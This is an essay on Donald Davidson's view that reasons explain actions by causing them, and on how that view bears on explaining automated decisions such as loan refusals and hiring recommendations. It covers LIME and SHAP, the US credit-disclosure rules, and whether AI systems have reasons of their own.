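# Davidson's "reasons as causes" and the explanation of AI decisions

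## Davidson's argument that reasons explain actions by causing them

Causalism, in the philosophy of action, is the view that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave its best-known defence in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson noted that a person can have a reason that fits an action without acting for that reason. He argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action.

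Davidson's argument has a new use in assessing explanations of automated decisions. Suppose an AI system refuses a loan, and the letter to the applicant gives unstable income as the reason. The income may be unstable, and that may be a fair ground for refusing credit, but the system may have refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, with income making no difference. Davidson was writing about people, who can similarly have a reason for an action and do it, but not for that reason.

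A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent in fact acted, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, and if she acts on that consideration, it is her motivating reason too. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, but it isn't why she acted. If she cites it to the press, she is offering an after-the-fact justification, which makes a decision look reasonable but played no part in producing it. A reason explanation explains an action by the agent's motivating reason.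 Davidson called this "rationalization", a misleading term because in everyday English it suggests the corrupt minister's excuse.

### What a primary reason is

On Davidson's account, a person's motivating reason for an action consists of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair the primary reason. He uses "pro attitude" broadly, for any state of favouring a kind of action, from a passing urge to a settled principle. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing, as when a man has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and never thinks it worthwhile, even as he gives in. People seldom mention both the attitude and the belief. A sailor who explains that easing the jib will stop the mainsail from backing has stated only a belief, since it is obvious that she wants to stop it.

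Davidson's formal condition, C1, also ties a primary reason to a description of the action. An agent's primary reason for an action A, under a description d, must combine a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has that property.

The qualification matters because one action has many descriptions, and reasons explain it under some of them but not others. In Davidson's example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the flipping and the alerting are the same event. In his teaching notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) reads the example as showing that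 the difference between intentional and unintentional action lies in the agent's beliefs and desires. The man wanted the light on and knew the switch would do it, but he had no such desire or knowledge about alerting the prowler.

A reason that meets C1 also justifies the action, but only in a sense that Davidson called "somewhat anaemic". From the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for acting that way. Even a jealous poisoner's reason justifies the poisoning in this sense. Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons explain actions only by justifying them in this way, and not by causing them.

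### The argument from "because"

Before Davidson, there was a strong consensus that reasons do not explain actions by causing them. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, many philosophers denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein, they held that to explain an action is to show its point by setting it among the agent's beliefs and goals and the surrounding rules and practices.

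Davidson's argument against them takes four steps.

1. Someone may have a reason to do a thing, and do it, without that reason being why.
2. In such a case the attitude and the belief fit the action just as C1 requires, so fit alone cannot separate the reason the person acted on from a reason the person merely had.
3. Some further connection must hold between an action and the reason that explains it. Ordinary speech marks it with the word "because".
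4. Causation is the best available account of that connection.

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, illustrates the problem with Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago: to see Carol and to see Steve. She goes only to see Carol. The two wishes fit the trip equally well, but a causalist can distinguish them by saying that only the wish to see Carol caused her to travel.

Davidson wrote that the central idea in explaining an action by a reason is that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". He anticipated the reply that justification, properly understood, already includes this "because". He answered that one may use the word that way, but then justification is as obscure as the thing it was meant to explain. He made the same point against A. I. Melden, a leading anti-causalist, whose example was a driver raising an arm to signal a turn. The driver may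 be approaching the turn, know that he ought to signal, and know that raising an arm is how to do it, yet raise his arm for some other reason. Even a full description of the setting therefore shows only that he had a reason to signal, not that he was signalling.

Davidson therefore added a causal condition, C2: "A primary reason for an action is its cause." He defended it only as the best account "failing a satisfactory alternative", so his argument depends on rival accounts being unsatisfactory. Kietzmann, in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, calls this Davidson's "master argument" and finds replies to it in the work of two of the best-known anti-causalists, Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright.

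Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, raises a different objection, that treating reasons as causes does not explain how we determine which reasons someone acts for. This is a fair description of Davidson's theory. The causal condition specifies what has to be true if Amelie went for Carol's sake, not how to find out whether she did. But a standard can be correct even if it is hard to apply, and anti-causalists had trouble even saying what a mistaken reason explanation would be mistaken about.

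### Objections and replies

Much of the 1963 paper responds to arguments that reasons cannot be causes. One was that beliefs and attitudes are states, while causes are events. Davidson pointed out that people often cite states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually an event associated with the state, such as the onset of a desire or, for Melden's driver, noticing that the turn has come.

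Davidson accepted that giving a reason redescribes the action, as when a raised arm turns out to be a signal. In the objection from redescription, his opponents concluded that the reason and the action are one event under two descriptions, so the reason cannot cause the action, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. This does not follow, because we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. For example, calling an injury a burn attributes it to heat, but nobody infers that the burn and the heat are the same thing.

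Davidson's opponents also argued that wanting to turn on the light cannot cause turning it on, because the two are connected in meaning, whereas causal connections are matters of fact. Davidson replied that whether a causal statement is a truth of logic depends on its wording. If A caused B, then "the cause of B" is another name for A, and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, yet A still caused B. He also doubted that the connection in meaning was as tight as his opponents supposed. Water-solubility can be defined by a single test, but a desire cannot, because it is also expressed in feelings and in behaviour other than the actions it explains.

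The objection from laws was harder to answer, and Davidson's reply to it has had the longest influence. On a view that goes back to David Hume, calling one event the cause of another implies a general law. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* that explanations by reasons seem not to imply one. If a man hands over money because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed, and added that no refinement would turn our rough generalisations about reasons into predictive laws. A consideration that looks afterwards like *the* reason was often one of many at the time, and the generalisations don't measure how much each one weighs.

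But he denied that this sets reasons apart from other causes. Anyone who watches a rock break a window can be certain of the cause without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Hume's principle may mean that "A caused B" implies a law framed in the same terms as the descriptions of A and B, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Davidson thought that only the weaker reading suits most causal explanations, and he supported it with an example about newspapers. Page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane, and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe that the hurricane caused. The event reported on page 5 therefore caused the event reported on page 13, but no one would look for a law linking events reported on those pages. He thought it only slightly less ridiculous to look for a law linking hurricanes with catastrophes.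 The laws that would predict the damage precisely would not be stated in either of those terms.

It follows that one event can be both a reason and a physical cause. The law covering "she left because she wanted to catch the train" need not mention wanting or leaving; its terms may be neurological or chemical. The onset of a desire and a change in a nervous system are then the same event under two descriptions, not rival causes. Davidson later developed this into a theory of mind, anomalous monism, in "Mental Events" (1970). The theory holds that mental events cause physical events, that all causation involves strict laws, and that there are no strict laws in mental terms. Mental events that are causally related to physical events must therefore have physical descriptions as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* traces the denial of strict mental laws to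 the way people ascribe beliefs and desires, which aims at making the whole person coherent and rational, an aim that has no counterpart in physics.

Whether a statement explains an event depends on how it describes the cause, even though the causal relation itself holds under any description. In the encyclopedia's example, Jack wakes Jill by stomping about a room. "Jack's walking in the room" correctly picks out the event that woke her, but only a description that mentions the stomping explains why she woke. A true report of the cause can therefore fail as a reason explanation if it describes the cause in the wrong terms.

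Another objection was that people normally know why they are doing something without observing themselves or gathering evidence, and it seemed that nobody could know a causal relation in that way. Davidson granted that such knowledge is unusual but denied that it is infallible. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive made him do it. Davidson also held that causal knowledge need not rest on a series of instances, since a single case is often enough to convince us that one thing caused another. Speaks objects, rightly it seems, that this reply removes an apparent contradiction without making this kind of self-knowledge any more intelligible. Davidson's admission that people can be wrong about their motives is more important, because if a sincere person with two reasons can name the wrong one, sincerity does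 not establish that a stated reason is the real one.

Melden's last worry was that a person whose desires cause her actions is a "helpless victim" of what goes on inside her. Davidson answered that some causes have no agent. These include states of a person, and when those states are also her reasons, they help make the action free and intentional.

### Why causation is not enough

C1 and C2 are necessary conditions. Davidson at first hoped to find sufficient ones, but he had given up by the time of "Freedom to Act" (1973). In his famous example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. His pro attitude and matching belief cause the behaviour they would justify, yet he does not choose to let go, and he does not let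 go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the reason causes the matching behaviour but in the wrong way.

Sometimes the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent's body. In an example Davidson borrowed from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's own practical reasoning, from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. Davidson was unsure whether such a condition could work even for the pigs. He was sure that it did not solve the case of the climber, where the chain goes wrong between the attitudes and the movement. It would not help to require that the belief and desire first produce a desire to let go, because one would then have to ask how they produced that desire and how that desire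 loosened the hand.

According to Speaks, the missing condition is that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way". It is hard to say what the right way is without using the idea of acting for a reason, which the theory is meant to analyse. A modest response is modelled on the causal theory of perception and leaves part of the task to empirical science. A more ambitious one separates basic actions, such as moving a finger, from what people do by means of them. On this view, a basic action is intentional only if the agent's attitudes keep guiding the movement while it lasts, and what the agent does by means of it is intentional only if it comes about according to plan. Continued guidance does seem to be what the climber's trembling hand lacks. Speaks also asks whether, until someone completes the account, Davidson's "because" is any less mysterious than his opponents'.

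Because of cases like the climber's, evidence that a want caused someone's behaviour is not enough to show that the person acted on that want. The case does not count against the causal condition itself, since nothing in the story suggests that a reason could explain an action without causing it.

### Non-causal answers to the challenge

Causalism has remained the majority view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described it as dominant in 2018. But Davidson's argument rests on the lack of an alternative, and several philosophers have proposed one. As Capraru recounts, Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying an action shows which reason the person acted for. If Amelie, as she travels, intends by travelling to see Carol, then that is why she is going, whether or not the intention caused anything. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose. On their view, Amelie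 travels *in order to* see Carol, and this fact about her purpose does not reduce to facts about causes.

*Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* gives the likely response to that appeal: Davidson could accept everything said about purposes and still analyse "in order to" in causal terms. Whether he could do so depends on the problem of deviant causal chains, which the climber example raises. In *Free Will and Action Explanation*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon argues that attempts to solve this problem fail, as do attempts to reduce purposes to causes. His position requires a basic kind of fact about purposes that a naturalist may not want to admit.

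Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, tries to avoid that drawback. On her account, the reason for an action is a larger activity of which the action is a part. For example, a woman buys eggs while she is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and working on a philosophy paper that will need an experiment with eggs. Her actual reason is the activity the purchase belongs to, which is settled by what she would do in other circumstances. If she would put the eggs back when her partner called to cancel the omelettes, then the omelettes are her reason. Sarah Paul has objected that causal processes must make such statements about what she would do true. Fritts answers that standard theories of these statements rely on the nearest possible situation and don't require causal laws.

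Backup reasons are a problem for this test. Fritts considers someone who believes she goes to the egg stand for omelettes but really goes because she is attracted to the seller. If the seller had been away, she would have gone for the omelettes anyway, so the attraction seems to make no difference. Fritts replies that the omelettes would first have to change from an idle reason into an active one. Because that is an extra change, she stays at home in the nearest situation without the seller. This reply does not work for a case described by Capraru, in which a shopper goes out for discounted avocados and never thinks of the yogurt that is also running low. If the discount had been cancelled, he would have consulted a checklist, as he always does when undecided, and gone out for the yogurt on it. This requires no extra change, because he already has the habit. The test therefore wrongly implies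 that the avocados were not his reason for going. Theories that define causation itself by what would have happened otherwise face the same kind of case, so it damages the test without directly supporting causalism.

Capraru nevertheless concedes that the non-causalists, Ginet above all, have given plausible answers to Davidson's original challenge, and offers a different argument for causalism. People's reasons predict their actions, imperfectly but far better than chance. This is what one would expect if reasons cause actions, and otherwise it looks like a vast coincidence. Ginet might reply that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions in the light of their reasons. But if "in the light of" means that the reasons cause the intentions, this account is causalist too, and if it means something else, the match between reasons and actions is still unexplained. Philosophers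 who grant that reasons cause actions, but deny that this is what makes them the reasons acted on, have to explain why their non-causal ingredient is present exactly where causation is.

The argument shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the opposing view. Capraru grants that a hidden common cause, producing first the reason and then the action, would also explain the match between them. The argument also concerns human conduct in general, so it does not help decide whether Amelie went for Carol or for Steve.

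Capraru leaves open Davidson's further claim that explaining an action by a reason means giving a causal explanation. Mark Risjord rejects this claim, though he agrees that reasons are causes. He thinks Davidson conflated whether reasons cause actions with whether they explain actions by causing them. A reason can cause an action even if that is not how it explains the action, much as the phrase "Jack's walking in the room" can name what woke Jill without explaining why she woke.

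## Deciding whether a decision needs a justification or a causal explanation

Someone who asks why a lender refused a loan may want to know whether the refusal was right, which calls for a normative reason, or what produced it, which calls for a causal explanation. A good answer to one question can be useless for the other. For example, an applicant who hears that her income was too low may take a second job before applying again, but this will not help her if income had nothing to do with the refusal.

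### A constructed loan case

Suppose a lender's system refuses all 100 applicants who live in one postcode and approves all 100 who live elsewhere. Low incomes are common in that postcode and rare outside it.

| | Low income | Higher income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode | 90 | 10 | All refused |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 90 | All approved |

Low income could justify a refusal, since it affects whether someone can repay, but it caused none of the refusals among the system's 200 decisions. If an analyst raises the income on a refused application and resubmits it, the system still refuses. If she changes the postcode instead, the system approves. An analyst who sees only incomes and decisions might conclude that the system refuses people with low incomes, because that rule matches 180 of the 200 decisions.

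The 180 matches are weak evidence, because in all of them the postcode predicts the same decision as the income. The two predictions differ for only 20 applicants, and the income rule is wrong about every one of them. If everyone in the postcode had a low income and nobody else did, the income rule would match all 200 decisions and still not be what produced them. Davidson's argument from "because" concerns the same problem in people. Nobody can repeat Amelie's trip to Chicago without Steve, but anyone with access to the lender's system can rerun an application with one detail changed.

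### How LIME and SHAP work

Real systems may have hundreds of inputs, and often nobody can tell from the internal parameters which inputs mattered. Post hoc explanation methods estimate this from outside the system. Two of the best known are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

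LIME explains one decision at a time. It generates many altered copies of the application, runs the system on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products. The coefficients are the explanation. A large one means that, for applications like this one, the decision is sensitive to that input. In the loan case, with two inputs that each take two values, only four versions of an application are possible. The system refuses both versions with the original postcode and approves both with a different one, so the fitted model, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, is

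refusal = 1 × (lives in the postcode) + 0 × (has a low income).

SHAP adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost among the players. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the formula with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she calls the taxi, it costs $10, and Bob adds $10 by joining. If Bob calls, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Alice's share is the average of the $10 and $5 she adds in the two orders, which is $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the system's output as the amount to divide. In principle, it adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how far each one shifts the output, though in practice it approximates this average.

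The result depends on which values replace the inputs not yet added. Take a low-income applicant from the refused postcode. Before any input is added, the chance of refusal is 50%, because the system refuses half of all applicants. One version of SHAP draws the replacement values at random from all applicants. Adding income then changes nothing in either order, so the postcode gets all 50 percentage points between the starting chance and certain refusal. Another version uses values typical of people who share the inputs already added. Since 90 of the 100 low-income applicants live in the refused postcode, adding income first raises the chance of refusal to 90%. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 20 points and the postcode gets 30. Income gets credit for a refusal it did not cause because this version measures how informative income is about the decision as well as what the decision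 depends on.

### Whether these methods reveal a system's reasons

Babic and colleagues argue that people look to LIME and SHAP for motivating reasons and get normative reasons at most. Their main objection is that the simple model used to explain a decision is not the system that made it. LIME's linear model reproduces the refusal of one applicant, Steve, but its coefficients would not hold for another, Stacey, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point can diverge from it elsewhere. They conclude that the coefficients are an after-the-fact justification for refusing Steve.

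This goes too far. LIME runs the system on altered applications, so it roughly measures what the output depends on in cases like Steve's. The analyst's income rule had no such basis, since she fitted it only to past decisions. Stacey's coefficients would differ, but that doesn't matter if the question is why the system refused Steve, because a lender can refuse two people on different grounds. The more serious worries are about accuracy. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that critics of LIME question how to choose the range of cases an explanation applies to, and point to the distorting effects of very small changes.

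The charge is fairer if "motivating reason" has Davidson's meaning, since a coefficient is neither a pro attitude nor a belief. LIME can show that a refusal depended on the postcode without showing that the system had any reason for refusing. Babic and colleagues use Davidson sparingly, citing him in a footnote on the term "causal reason". They define this as the actual reason without which the agent would not have acted, and they say that their argument does not depend on whether reasons can be causes. Their definition is narrower than his causal condition, because a reason can cause an action even when a backup reason would have led to the same action without it, as in Capraru's example of the avocado shopper.

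They also tend to treat motivating reasons and mechanisms as the same thing. They point out that a parent who asks a child why he threw a rock at a window does not want to hear how he bent down and moved his arm, and they infer that the parent wants a justification. But the child might also say that he wanted to see the glass break. This is a reason explanation, which neither justifies throwing the rock nor describes a mechanism, and many parents would want to hear it.

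### Trusting a decision that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues want justifiability instead of explanations. On their account, an automated decision is justifiable if there is an acceptable enough ethical justification for the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. In their example, nobody would trust a procedure for allocating organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, even though the procedure is open, otherwise fair and simple enough for anyone to understand.

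Their main analogy is with courts. An American appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge applied the law correctly and gave sound reasons. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she reviews the reasons in his written opinion rather than what actually caused his decision.

Babic and colleagues apply this to Tom, a patient an algorithm has placed low in a queue for kidneys. They think output from LIME or SHAP would give him neither the system's motivating reason nor a good normative one. He needs a moral argument that weighs his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely survival against those of other patients, perhaps with a rule that race must never count. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health and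 the next 50 to healthy Black patients in their twenties, with Tom in place 57. It is hard to see what could justify that order. They conclude that what matters to people like Tom is a right to a justification, not an explanation, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can readily understand it.

This is persuasive where the fairness of the outcome is in dispute, since no description of the algorithm would make Tom's place in the queue fair. But several of their own examples depend on what produced the outcome. They allow that the same queue might be justifiable if a coin flip had settled everyone's place. They also imagine hospitals that treat the sickest flu patients first and so refuse Black patients four times as often as white patients. In their view, whether that discredits the policy depends on whether white patients really are sicker or doctors are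 missing illness in Black patients. The sports-car penalty would be hard to spot from results alone, and people would stop trusting the procedure once they learned what it depended on. Babic and colleagues also grant that an appeals judge would have to consider evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. A reviewer who judged the lender's refusals only by whether a sound reason was available would uphold 90 of them on grounds of income and never find out about the postcode.

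### When a simplified explanation is enough

Zerilli agrees that people affected by automated decisions seldom need to know the full mechanism, but he defends post hoc explanation methods. He argues that an explanation is often enough for someone to judge whether a decision is justified if it has roughly the form of a belief and a desire and tracks the system's behaviour. For example, someone can judge a council's ban on tall buildings by knowing that the councillors wanted to protect local recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so, without seeing scans of their brains. If people accept such explanations from human officials, Zerilli thinks they should accept them from a machine in the same role, unless there is a special reason not to. He claims only that something in machines plays the part that beliefs play in interpreting and predicting what people do, not that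 machines literally have beliefs.

One of Zerilli's examples is an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied on snow in the background, because the training photographs of wolves generally had snow in them. Zerilli restates this as the belief that snow in an image indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that this is a bad reason. LIME is a post hoc method, and here it provided what was needed to judge the decision, which Babic and colleagues doubt such methods can do.

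Zerilli accepts a version of the causal condition. He says we must know why a decision was made before we can call it justified, so we must know that the factors cited were "in fact operative". But his test for this is whether the factors predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as people's explanations predict their own decisions. The analyst's income rule predicts 90% of the lender's decisions, far better than chance, even though income was not operative in any of them.

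Zerilli discusses a similar problem. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, but does not use race. He says an explanation that cited race would be misleading "in some measure", though still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might well help someone studying how the model treats different groups, but it would mislead a prisoner who wanted to challenge the score by showing that the model had used a fact it shouldn't have used. A stricter reading of Zerilli's test would avoid the difficulty. He says an explanation should also predict outputs for inputs the system has not met before. The income rule fails this requirement if those inputs include applications with the income changed and the postcode left the same.

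Sometimes people know what a decision depended on and still cannot tell whether it was justified. Zerilli's example is a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The link probably exists because hospitals treat pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma, not because asthma protects them. A doctor who knew only that the system counted asthma in a patient's favour would know what caused the recommendation, but could not judge it without knowing about the treatment. Zerilli accepts that such cases call for a deeper explanation.

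### Living up to a stated reason

Zerilli argues, in part, that people's explanations of their own decisions are no more reliable than those available for machines. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this comparison leaves out how people, after giving a reason, often regulate themselves so that their later thoughts and actions fit it. They do this partly because others will criticise them if they don't. AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation.

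Choice-blindness experiments by Johansson and colleagues illustrate the difference. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When participants later chose between the same pictures, they tended to pick the face they had defended, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence against trusting people's stated reasons. LIME has no comparable effect on the model it explains. If an explanation system wrongly reports that a model relied on age when it relied on ethnicity, the report will stay wrong until a programmer steps in.

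Peters's point is about future decisions, whereas Davidson's causal condition applies to a decision already made. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of his postcode but writes "low income" in the letter has given a false explanation, even if she decides every later case on income. Peters does not suggest that a commitment can change a past cause. The commitment matters more to the next applicant, who can reasonably expect the officer to apply the reason she gave. A lender that uses software could make a similar commitment, but would have to change the software to keep it.

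### The US rule on credit refusals

American lenders already work under a rule that resembles the causal condition. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, in *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

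The rule separates the cause of a refusal from its justification. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if their bearing on creditworthiness is unclear. It may not substitute a reason that sounds better. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

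A letter citing low income would break this rule if the lender's system did not score income at all. The case is harder if the lender considered income but refused because of the postcode. Requiring that a factor was "actually considered" is weaker than Davidson's condition that it caused the decision, since people consider many things that do not affect their decisions. The rule comes closer to Davidson's condition by also requiring the lender to disclose all the principal reasons.

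Under the interpretation, lenders may find those reasons by picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, or by any method with substantially similar results. They do not have to change one factor at a time. On a scorecard that simply adds up points, raising the applicant's score on a factor to the average would raise the total by the same amount, so ranking factors by shortfall reflects what the score depends on. A model whose inputs interact may have no separate score for each factor, and the lender then needs a method like SHAP.

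The rule's wording has survived two recent changes in policy. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms. Under the circular, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a breach by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The withdrawal did not affect the official interpretation, which has its own legal standing. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* states that lenders who comply with the interpretation in good faith are protected from civil liability, and that the regulation covers decisions by both people and scoring systems.

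The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the reasons lenders must give. The bureau's published interpretation still had the same wording in August. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the amendments in federal court on October 29.

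One of the amendments makes the cause of a refusal more important by removing the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently on a prohibited basis, which includes the race of other residents in the neighbourhood of a property offered as collateral. Under the commentary reproduced by the Federal Reserve, such treatment is unlawful if the lender's asserted reason is "a pretext for discrimination". A pretext can be a good reason for refusing a loan, so a court has to ask whether the lender actually refused for that reason.

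## Deciding whether an AI system has reasons of its own

A court looking for a pretext can assume that the people running the lender had motives, but nobody can safely assume that the lender's software did. On Davidson's account, people act for a reason only when a primary reason, a pro attitude joined to a matching belief, causes what they do. In the constructed loan case, the postcode caused every refusal, but it would be the software's own reason only if something in the software served as the pro attitude and something served as the belief.

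Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone behaves in a certain way from the reasons for which they act. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but he did not treat it as a reason to stay away. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does treat it as a reason to go. A robot's programming and surroundings supply reasons why it behaves as it does, which Sandis calls structuring and triggering causes. It is harder to say whether a robot can act in the light of something that it takes to favour the action.

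### A functional account of motivating reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that software can have motivating reasons in a loose, functional sense. On their account, a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output, such as whether it recommends an action. The information may be false, just as someone may eat spinach because she wrongly believes that it is a good source of iron. The system does not have to be aware of anything. They similarly count a system as reasoning if it is disposed to give certain recommendations when it has the relevant information.

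This account keeps part of Davidson's causal condition, because a reason explanation has to cite information that "actually contributed" to the recommendation, not a confabulation. In the loan case, the system's reason would therefore be the postcode, not low income. But the account leaves out the pro attitude, since information about where an applicant lives is at most the counterpart of a belief.

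Baum and colleagues recognise that a neural network may be hard to explain in this way, because it may have no decision process in the relevant sense, or one that is spread across thousands of artificial neurons, or one that people could not understand. They reply that people's explanations of their own actions also approximate something far more complex. Where a system has no reasoning process to report, they would interpret its regular behaviour from outside, perhaps by building a simpler system that imitates it, much as LIME does. To respect their own ban on confabulation, the simpler system would have to respond to altered inputs as the original does, which the analyst's income rule did not do.

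### What a hiring manager needs to know

Their main example shows what such an explanation is for. Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system as one source of advice. He has read the ten best applications and placed April, a Black woman, in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason against hiring her.

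Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which is true, so any decision he makes will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues allow that he might sometimes be able to judge from past performance whether to trust the system or himself. But their records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish whether an earlier hire was the best candidate available. He also can't dismiss the disagreement as a rare case, because a system that helps only when it agrees with him adds nothing.

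The lack of an explanation also affects what Herbert is responsible for. Like Davidson's man at the light switch, he knows what he is doing under one description but not under another. If he follows a biased recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination.

They also argue that Herbert needs to know what part each piece of information played. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe might cancel the degree's value, or it might count against April in its own right, as evidence of poor character. If Herbert hears only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell which happened, and he may agree with one but not the other. In their version, he thinks the bribe cancels the degree's value but also counts in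 April's favour, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

Two made-up systems for scoring applicants make the difference precise. Let *y* be 1 for a Yale graduate and 0 for anyone else, and let *b* be 1 if a parent paid a bribe and 0 if not. The first system's score is 2*y*(1 − *b*), so a bribe cancels the credit for a Yale degree and has no other effect. The second system's score is 2*y* − 2*b*, so a bribe lowers the applicant's score whether or not they went to Yale.

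| Applicant | Bribe cancels the degree | Bribe counts against the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Yale, no bribe | 2 | 2 |
| Yale, bribe | 0 | 0 |
| No Yale, no bribe | 0 | 0 |
| No Yale, failed bribe | 0 | −2 |

Removing the bribe from April's application raises her score from 0 to 2 in both systems. The two systems would differ only for an applicant whose parents paid a bribe that failed. Herbert needs to know about this difference, as Baum and colleagues say, but an analyst could find it by running more variations, without deciding whether either system favours anything. The case supports detailed causal explanations at least as well as it supports the view that software has reasons.

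Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend the stronger claim that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. One might continue, as the 2022 article suggests, that a system that works well responds to facts that really do favour its recommendations, and does so across many situations, so its success is not luck. But a smoke alarm also responds reliably to a good reason for leaving the building, and few people would say that it has a reason for ringing. If the hiring system is different, it must be because of how it combines information, for instance by letting a bribe cancel the value of a degree.

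In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, Schmidt says that no AI system yet has a broad range of genuine, rather than simulated, mental abilities. Schmidt also doubts that current systems have "two-way powers", the ability to either do something or refrain from it at a given moment. Both views are consistent with attributing reasons to these systems in the functional sense, which shows how little that sense requires.

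### Graff's case against machine reasons

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both the view of Baum and colleagues and a similar view that Zerilli bases on Daniel Dennett's analysis of everyday psychology. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits black-box models or the methods that explain them.

According to causal and dispositional theories, an agent's reasons lie in states that cause the action or dispose the agent towards it. Graff objects that a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, that of counting something in favour of an action, and that it is unclear how any such states in a black-box model could ground this attitude. A large coefficient on the postcode makes refusal more likely, but this does not show that the model counts the postcode in favour of refusal, since ice on a pavement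 also makes a fall more likely without favouring it.

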